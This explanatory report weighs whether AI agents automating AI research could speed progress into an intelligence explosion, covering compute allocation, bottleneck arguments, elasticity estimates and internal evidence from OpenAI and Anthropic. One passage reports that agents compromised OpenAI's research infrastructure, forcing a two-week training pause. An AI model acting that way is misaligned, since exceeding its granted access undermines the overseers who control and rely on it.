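| Extra customers pay the full price | $400 million | $600 million | Research |
| Extra customers pay only half the price | $400 million | $300 million | Customers |
| Rivals copy the method after six months, and competition removes the extra revenue | $400 million | $300 million | Customers |
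| The company moves another 10,000 chips to research, which raises the improvement from 15 to 22 per cent | A further $400 million | A further $280 million | Customers, for the second 10,000 chips |
| The company owns a million chips and moves 10,000 to research | $400 million | $6 billion | Research |

The last row shows why large companies have more reason to do research. The automated researchers cost the same as before, but their discovery now improves ten times as many chips. Sales growth can therefore make research more attractive to a company, even though research and customers compete for the same chips.

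The example leaves out several factors. The improvement would also let the company run more automated researchers in the next round, and a better model might attract new customers, so research could be worth more than the table suggests. But the researchers would need chips for experiments as well as chips to run on, and a company that needed cash this year might have to serve customers even if research would pay more later.

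The table also leaves out benefits to the public. Customers may get far more value from the service than the $40,000 per chip they pay. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that broad automation is worth more to the economy, companies could still use most of their AI for research. It is also possible that research is worth more to the economy but companies use most of their AI for other work.

### How Anthropic divides its computing power

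Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. That split is surprising for a company with $16.3 billion of revenue in those six months. A third of $8.9 billion is about $3 billion, so each dollar of compute that served customers brought in more than five dollars of revenue.

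If Anthropic could have earned five dollars for each additional dollar of compute, moving chips from research to customers would have been very profitable in the short run. Perhaps it ran out of customers willing to pay that much, or expected an even higher return from research. The figures are consistent with either explanation, because they give the average return on a chip, while the decision depends on the return from the next one. They do show that a company can earn enough from a minority of its compute to pay for all of it, so revenue from customers can support AI progress even when most chips are used for something else.

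Anthropic's split is weaker evidence about where AI labour goes, because R&D compute normally includes training runs for models that customers will later use and experiments that human researchers designed. A company could spend most of its compute in these ways and still sell nearly all the work its models do. The relevant comparison is between the inference compute that runs models as researchers and the inference compute that serves customers. OpenAI has reported rapid growth in its internal use of coding models, but growth alone does not show what share of its inference compute that use takes up.

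### What would distinguish the two views

Both views predict that AI will automate coding early, so the success of coding tools is weak evidence for either one. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code, which writes software for customers, and Claude Cowork. Coding is also most of a research engineer's work, so a company that trains a better coding model improves both its product and its research tools. It has to choose between customers and research only when it decides where to run the model.

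The views differ about jobs that involve neither coding nor AI research. Suppose an AI company's models could run whole research projects, from choosing the question to interpreting the results, and the company could keep up its pace of progress without human researchers. If those models still could not replace most estate agents, IT professionals or video editors, Erdil and Barnett would be wrong about the order. They would be right if AI could do many such jobs from start to finish while people still had to choose and interpret the experiments in AI research. The comparison should be between what AI can do in each case, because regulation or slow adoption could keep people in jobs that AI can already do.

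Once their models can do AI research, how companies divide inference compute between customers and their own research would indicate where they expect the larger profit. If the research share kept rising even as total inference compute grew many times over, companies would still be finding good uses for more automated researchers. If the share rose at first and then fell as customers took most of the new chips, research would have become the smaller market for AI labour, as Erdil and Barnett expect.

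## The case that bottlenecks will keep the speed-up small

A company could put most of its AI labour into research and still speed up progress only a little, because research needs several inputs at once. If AI makes some of them abundant, the scarce ones limit the pace. People who make this argument accept that AI will help researchers but doubt that it could compress years of progress into months.

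Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, weigh several possible bottlenecks besides the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. One is time, since a single training run can take three months or more. Another is data, because the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace. Developers have partly overcome this shortage in mathematics and coding by training models on their own successful attempts. Most of the debate concerns two other bottlenecks: tasks that still need people, and computing power for experiments.

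### Tasks that still need people

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 hours, and AI becomes able to do 80 of them. If AI labour is free and instant, the team spends only 20 hours on each project and completes five projects in the time one used to take. Further AI labour adds nothing, because every project still needs 20 human hours. Economists call such tasks strict complements, meaning that each is useful only in a fixed proportion to the others.

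Real research is probably more flexible. A team with unlimited AI labour could check every result ten times and write code for many versions of an idea, and so get by with less human judgement per discovery. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula that covers both cases. If α is the share of the work that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by at most

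(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

For strict complements σ is 0, so automating 80 per cent of the work gives a ceiling of 1/0.2, or 5. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which raises the ceiling to 5 to the power 2.56, or about 62. The gap between the two cases widens as AI takes over more of the work:

| Share of work automated | Ceiling on research output, strict complements | Ceiling on research output, elasticity of 0.61 |
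|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80 per cent | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 95 per cent | 20 times | about 2,200 times |

Getting near the higher ceilings takes a great deal of AI labour. With 80 per cent of the work automated and an elasticity of 0.61, AI labour equal to ten times the human staff would multiply research output by about 10. A hundred times the staff would multiply it by about 32, and a thousand times by about 52. AI progress would also speed up less than research output, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

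Nobody has measured the elasticity for AI research. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, and such models rely on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy. He allows for anything from 0 to 0.83, which puts the maximum speed-up with 80 per cent of the work automated anywhere from 5 times to about 13,000 times. The reasoning that human tasks will hold research back is sound, but it gives very little indication of how large the speed-up could get first.

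### How fast the ceiling rises

The ceiling on the speed-up also rises as AI does more of the work. If AI goes from doing 80 per cent of the work to 90 per cent, the ceiling doubles, even under strict complements. People will hold progress back for long only if AI is slow to take over the remaining tasks. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, modelled how fast automation has to be for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of human researchers and chips.

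Tadepalli's model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a chip can do on those tasks. Earlier models usually added all research labour together. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, adding more copies of an AI doesn't let them do a task that is beyond its capability.

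Progress accelerates only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone give a company more and more AI labour for the automated tasks, but its output is still limited by the tasks that humans do. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. A company with AI labour equal to ten times its human staff could then never produce more than 11 times what the staff produced alone, even if AI learned to do nearly everything.

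Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns to research. Returns above one mean that each doubling of total research effort improves AI by more than enough to supply the next doubling. To estimate the returns for efficiency, he pools four studies and concludes that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4 times a year. Efficiency has therefore grown only slightly faster than research effort, which puts the returns at 1.07.

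For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon allows AI to take over about 60 per cent of the work that previously only people could do. The returns for capability are then 3.45, so each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling set by human tasks about 11-fold.

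On these central figures, human tasks would not stop an acceleration, and efficiency would barely allow one. But the 95 per cent intervals are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from its plausible range, and progress accelerated in 49 per cent of them. In another 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7 per cent the reverse happened. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

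The estimate for capability is less certain than its distance from one suggests. Only 15 of the tasks behind it took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours, while a research project can last months. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, the pattern of task lengths changes enough to lower the estimated returns to about 1.4. Assuming strict complements has a similar effect. With both changes, the returns would be about 0.5, and human tasks would eventually slow progress. Chan and colleagues likewise think hard tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough, but they note that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard.

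Cunningham and colleagues use other evidence and reach a more cautious result. They calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research output by at least 15 per cent. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers, so a fourfold gain works out at about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made the staff more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been growing, in which case the latest points raise productivity by more than the average.

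### Growth spurts and narrow progress

An acceleration could start and then fade. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model training than others, which would produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computation, and that AI can improve the methods that use only half of them. If AI cuts the computation for that half to a tenth, the total falls from 100 to 55. Another tenfold cut lowers the total only to 50.5, and no further progress on that half can bring it below 50.

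Some methods also have a natural limit. A kernel that already runs at 50 per cent of a chip's possible speed, for example, can only double in speed once more. AI engineers might achieve that in a month, where people would have taken two years, and progress would look explosive for that month and then stop. Other methods have improved by factors of hundreds or more and may have a long way to go, so a company could perhaps have several such spurts in a row by moving its AI researchers from one area to the next, as long as there were new areas in which AI was useful.

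In July 2026, METR tested AI agents on a public contest to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as quickly as possible. Contributors to the contest told METR that each 1 per cent of extra speed costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress had roughly levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that spending more on AI researchers currently brings rapidly shrinking gains. The evidence is thin because the agents' results come from a single run on one problem. Newer models may also keep finding improvements for longer.

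Progress could also stay narrow. AI agents might be good at raising benchmark scores but poor at making the breakthroughs that would give a model research taste or let it learn efficiently in an unfamiliar setting. Each generation would then be better at tuning algorithms but no better at the work that still needed people, and that work would remain a bottleneck even as AI improved faster and faster at everything else. This would be a more serious problem for the feedback loop than slow progress at, say, video editing, because research itself needs the missing abilities.

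Cunningham and colleagues also describe how narrow progress might become broad. A system optimising only for a benchmark score could discover an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps learning while people use it. Such a discovery is plausible because, as Dwarkesh Patel notes, methods developed for translation or school mathematics turned out to work much more widely. But human researchers noticed and developed those wider uses, and it is unknown whether a narrow AI system would do the same.

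### Why ideas need experiments

AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will help. They have to train one model with it and one without it, and compare the results. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, so companies test promising ideas on larger and larger models before they risk a full training run. If a company has enough chips for a thousand of these tests a month, a million researchers can still run only a thousand tests a month. The extra researchers help only by choosing and designing the tests better.

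Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, only 10 per cent of it on final training runs. The other 90 per cent paid for tests at different scales, basic research and the generation of artificial training data, among other things, so experiments in the strict sense took somewhat less than 90 per cent. Epoch AI based these figures on reports of OpenAI's total compute costs and its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. The figures show that OpenAI considered this work worth paying for, but they don't show how much progress it would have made with half as many experiments.

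If researchers and compute are complements, the speed of software progress also has a limit, however many AI researchers a company runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, calculates this limit under various assumptions. Researchers at Epoch AI had raised this objection, citing a study of American manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If the same elasticity applies to AI research, and labour and compute have equal weight in it, software could progress at most about six times as fast as now without more chips. Davidson reports that other economic estimates imply maximum speeds from 2 to 100 times today's pace.

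Most of these ceilings would still allow a considerable speed-up. At six times today's pace, a year's software progress would take two months. But the pace could not keep rising past the ceiling, and it would fall again as ideas got harder to find.

### Two readings of the same budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI companies directly. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. For each observation, they estimated the number of employees, average wages, the price of computation and the amount of computation used for research.

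Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily compute can replace researchers from how companies respond to prices. Over the period, computation became much cheaper relative to wages. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying far more computation per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly change its mix. They found a large response, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, compute and researchers are good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

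They then repeated the calculation, assuming instead that the useful input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, which take more computation as models grow. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and large experiments strict complements. In that case, a software-only explosion could happen only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, partly because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

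The two results differ because the price of a unit of computation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both calculations, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. If researchers need computation in general, companies were switching to it from something else as it got cheaper. But if researchers need experiments near full size, companies were spending a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without it.

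Neither result is reliable enough to settle the matter. If the simpler calculation were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. The calculation with large experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu used one press report on how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024 to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of large experiments never changed. It also fits badly with Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs, though the press report may have counted many experimental runs as training.

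### Improvements that need large scale

Past software progress may have depended on growing computing power. One widely used estimate is that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small modern model, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components saved less than half of the computation, and all the changes they tested this way added up to less than a tenfold gain.

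The benefits also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 21.7-fold efficiency advantage for the small modern model over an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Its advantage grows with the amount of computation, and by extrapolation it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. Correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data also helps most at large scale. Extrapolating to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency, and these two changes contributed 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

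This matters for any forecast of what AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips, because some of the progress that people have credited to a steady stream of discoveries came from using two discoveries at ever larger scale. Without those two discoveries, only a 2.6-fold gain remains for the whole period. This is by far the lowest of Tadepalli's four estimates of efficiency progress. Used alone, it would put the returns for efficiency at about 0.1, far too low for an acceleration.

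That would be too pessimistic for a company that already has enormous computing power. If its AI researchers invented another architecture as good as the transformer, it could get the full benefit at once. It would lose only the further gains that growing scale used to bring each year. The largest model in the study's experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. They also leave out post-training, which has since become a large part of AI development.

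Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but explain it differently. AI companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale. They had little reason to look for methods that made better use of a fixed amount of computation. University researchers, who have fewer chips, already do more of this. If a company told its AI researchers to improve a model without new chips, they would look for these methods instead and might find improvements that nobody had tried hard to find. No leading company has had to rely on such a search, so there is no record of what one would find there.

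### The case for smaller and better experiments

Davidson accepts that compute might eventually become a hard limit, but thinks it probably would not do so until an explosion was well under way. One of his reasons is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability with the same chips.

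A sceptic can answer that only experiments near full size count. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of these, because it also uses the algorithms to train a more capable model, and the experiments have to be close to that model's size. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments that could be run has fallen considerably over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

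This is a strong reply, but the results of Gundlach and colleagues weaken it. Progress may have looked steady partly because growing scale kept increasing the value of the transformer, which was invented in 2017. That part of the progress needed bigger training runs but few new discoveries. It would stop if the stock of chips were fixed, and the effects of a shortage of large experiments might then become visible.

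Davidson also expects abundant AI labour to learn more from each experiment. AI researchers could think through a design more carefully, predict which tests were likely to fail, and stop a test as soon as its outcome was clear. They could also learn to predict the behaviour of large models from tests on very small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some such predictions and might improve them. But they describe the evidence on compute as mixed overall, because tests on small models may become less informative as the largest models grow.

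The economic estimates that Davidson criticises come from factories and similar businesses, where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas in an explosion AI labour would grow many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. If that is right, the limit of six times implied by the manufacturing study looks too low, since AI could go beyond the best people. However, the survey is weak evidence, because only eight people answered and they were guessing about something none of them has seen.

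Some kinds of AI research also need less compute than others. If large training experiments became the bottleneck, researchers could turn to better tools for existing models or to new sources of data. Davidson therefore thinks that progress depends on the best available line of research, whereas the economists' formula treats every input as necessary. The formula fits better if researchers soon exhaust the alternatives, as Cunningham and colleagues' argument about growth spurts implies they will.

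Davidson himself guesses that the maximum speed is at least 30 times today's pace. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. Because that outcome is so extreme, even a 10 per cent chance of it is far from the view that compute will keep any speed-up small. He calls the note rough and says further research could change his mind.

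### Trials that could measure the bottleneck

More argument about old data is unlikely to resolve this. In 2025 Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI proposed that AI researchers run experiments on research itself. One proposal is to give researchers compute budgets of random sizes and see how much each discovers. Random assignment matters because the best researchers usually get the most chips, which makes it hard to tell whether the people or the chips produced the results.

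They also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If most do, companies could replace many expensive experiments with cheap ones. Their third proposal was to measure how much past progress in software came from better data. If most of it did, AI that is good at designing algorithms might speed up software progress less than people expect.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the number of researchers as well as the compute, and replacing some of the people with AI labour to save money. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice both. Suppose managers expected 10 per cent more progress from doubling either one and 80 per cent more from doubling both. Researchers and compute would then be strong complements, and adding many AI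 researchers would achieve little without more chips. If doubling the researchers alone gave 60 per cent more progress, the bottleneck would be much weaker.

The trials have two limitations. Only a company that can afford a full-size training run can check whether a method works at full size, and such companies publish little about their research. Doubling a team's compute is also a small change compared with the growth in AI labour that an explosion would involve. Even if a trial showed that researchers and compute can easily replace each other today, a bottleneck could still appear when there are a thousand times as many researchers.

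### Forecasts of a small speed-up

Some people expect the main bottleneck to lie outside AI companies. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. This could be true even if research at AI companies sped up a great deal. Slow adoption would also slow the research if it left AI companies unable to pay for more chips. There is no sign of that problem so far at Anthropic, whose revenue grew about thirtyfold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

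In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events. The median expert gave a probability of 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent.

The forecasters made these predictions 15 months before METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had until October 2025. The estimate covers only one company and measures capabilities rather than effective compute, so it does not show that the forecasters were wrong. But such an early doubling of the pace makes a threefold acceleration by 2029 look considerably more likely than 8 per cent, unless one of the bottlenecks starts to limit progress soon.

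## What AI systems now do inside AI companies, and how much it helps

AI companies now use large numbers of agents in their research departments. These are models that can run programs, look at the results and continue towards a goal without a person directing every step. Most public evidence about them comes from benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI really automates (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Figures from inside the companies are more useful, and OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish some. An agent's hours or lines of code are easy to count, but it is much harder to measure how much its work improved the next model.

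### The work that researchers hand to agents

In mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 days for every day worked by a person. OpenAI calculated this by adding up the agents' running time and dividing it into eight-hour days. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the staff's. The ratio measures effort rather than results, so if a researcher sets four agents to work on the same bug and keeps only the best fix, the running time of all four still counts.

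At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent time a day, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported bills of up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI said in July that internal coding inference had increased its share of research compute 100-fold in six months. This is harder to interpret, because the share must have started at 1 per cent or less and could still be modest.

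OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work, from deciding what to study to reporting the findings. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Counting output in tokens understates planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence and a program takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

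Some of the best evidence that the agents are useful is a decline in researchers' requests for help from colleagues, which doesn't depend on anyone estimating their own productivity. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic.

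Agents are much better at some tasks than others. In measurements OpenAI published on 18 November, agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to Udinmwen. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference. They often need guidance on longer work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours.

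Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its Claude models succeeded at 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding tasks that staff gave them, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally have taken two to three days.

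The two companies' success rates are not comparable, because the tasks differ and each company used its own AI system to decide which sessions had succeeded. OpenAI's September figures also leave out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates also depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The rate could stay flat as the models improve if researchers attempt harder tasks, or rise without any improvement in the models if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

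Agents can also delay a company's research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Measures of agent hours or code do not account for this lost time.

### What AI has improved

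A large gain in one component can produce only a small gain overall. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system announced in 2025 that writes and tests many versions of a program, made one kernel used in training the Gemini models 23 per cent faster. This cut training time by only 1 per cent, which implies that the kernel had taken up about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide.

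Speed-ups were far larger in Anthropic's test of small training programs, at 52-fold for Mythos Preview, but they need the same caution. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it is not a measure of how much real training would speed up. The result is useful for comparing models with each other and with a person given the same code.

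Anthropic's clearest example of AI work in deployment is from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's customer-facing service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic says the fixes would not otherwise have been made, so the estimate doesn't mean that it saved four years of an engineer's time.

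AI has also developed a training method, though only at small scale. Anthropic gave agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one. The aim was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

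That failure to transfer is also the main difficulty with architecture. A company can check a new kernel quickly, but it has to test a new architecture in larger and larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to contribute most to work that takes little time and compute to check, such as making inference faster or getting better results from an existing model, and less to architecture.

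The time and computing power needed to check an idea matter because agents can make up for poor judgement by making many attempts. Suppose only one in a thousand of an agent's ideas is good. The agent can try a thousand kernels in 17 hours if each test takes a minute, but trying a thousand architectures would take 19 years if each test occupies the company's research cluster for a week. An agent working on architecture therefore needs better ideas, or a way to predict which ones will fail.

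AI can still fail at tasks whose results are easy to check. The failure rate on OpenAI's complex inference tasks, for example, was 75 per cent. Globaia, summarising METR's investigation at Anthropic, reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers there described "signs of life". Most of the benefit came from AI assisting researchers.

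### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the company's shared code base, usually after a review. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged in May. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

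Thomas Kwa of METR estimated how an eightfold increase in code would affect research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, research output then rises by a factor of 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8.

This result hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, researchers would move time from coding to other work. They could then produce eight times the code only if AI had made each hour of coding perhaps 23 times as productive, and their research output would rise 2.75-fold. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend nearly all their time on coding. A fourfold gain per hour would then explain the eightfold increase in code, and research output would rise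 3.1-fold. The estimate is more sensitive to the assumption that coding took half of researchers' time.

How much AI helps also depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early METR trial, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. With both corrections, research output rises by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1.

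Wordier code probably does not explain most of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. According to Kwa, AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and the newer models were not much wordier than the older ones.

A more serious problem is that the ease of producing code encourages people to make things they don't need. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one routine check. Some people may also write more code because it has become more fun. Anthropic reports that its staff now have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue, and that human review of code has become a bottleneck. After weighing these points, Kwa's best estimate is that coding agents multiply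 a researcher's output by about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

### What researchers report about themselves

The fourfold uplift reported by Anthropic's staff is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in its research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. It expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought carefully about the question.

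METR (2026) got lower estimates by asking about value. Between February and April, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. Their median estimate was that AI made their tasks three times faster, but when asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, they gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, even though the project barely needed it. If the same gap exists at Anthropic, a fourfold rise in output could mean a much smaller rise in useful research.

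METR's survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded, and many of the other respondents were contacts of its staff. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR was able to check the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier trial in which developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

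The two surveys also covered different people. Anthropic's staff were probably using a newer model than most of METR's respondents, and they know how to get the most out of it, so their uplift may really have been larger. But Anthropic has a mixed record with surveys. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for counting a missing answer to one survey question as a negative one, and recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

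A controlled trial that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI would normally settle such a dispute. But METR (2026) found in February that 30 to 50 per cent of the developers in its trial were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with these tasks, so the trial underestimates the benefit. Surveys seem to overestimate it, and the true uplift may lie between the two.

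### From productive researchers to faster progress

If researchers produce four times as much, AI still won't progress four times as fast unless they also get more compute for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the pace of R&D rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. The remaining 0.45 belongs to compute. The formula gives these results when compute stays the same:

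| Evidence | Researchers' output | Pace of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median for value | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| METR's survey, highest median for value | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Kwa's best estimate for Anthropic | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times | 2.1 times |

The exponent in this formula is a guess. With it, researchers have to become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says about five times, and adds that a model from the AI Futures Project implies about eight. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which means making researchers around 40 times as productive. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that figure, and thinks a 40-fold speed-up of labour would much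 more than double the pace.

These differences matter more than whether the staff's estimate should have been 4 or 2.5. A true fourfold uplift would already have doubled the pace of AI progress if Greenblatt's formula is right, but would hardly have changed it if Anthropic is right. Anthropic's view fits its statement in April that the acceleration was "well short of" a doubling.

### Choosing the next experiment

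The measures above mostly concern carrying out research. Anthropic has also tested whether its models can decide what to do next. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, drawn from real sessions in early 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. Each model was given only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which was told how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's step or the model's was better.

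Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model the previous November. Cunningham and colleagues cite the result as evidence that acceleration is plausible. It does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person did badly. On another 127 moments, when the person's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

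A researcher who always followed the model's advice would therefore do better when they were going wrong and worse when they were on track. If the two situations were equally common, the model's advice would beat the researcher's own choice about 42 per cent of the time. The advice would be very valuable to someone who could tell when they were going wrong, but people usually can't tell at the time.

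The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence because the models were tested on the same 129 moments, though with so small a sample, chance could account for several points of the rise. The test also covers only short-range decisions within a project a person has already chosen. Deciding which projects should get a month of the company's chips is a different skill, and Anthropic says large gaps remain in its models' ability to choose goals.

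### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Measuring the overall pace of progress avoids having to infer it from code or survey answers. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled.

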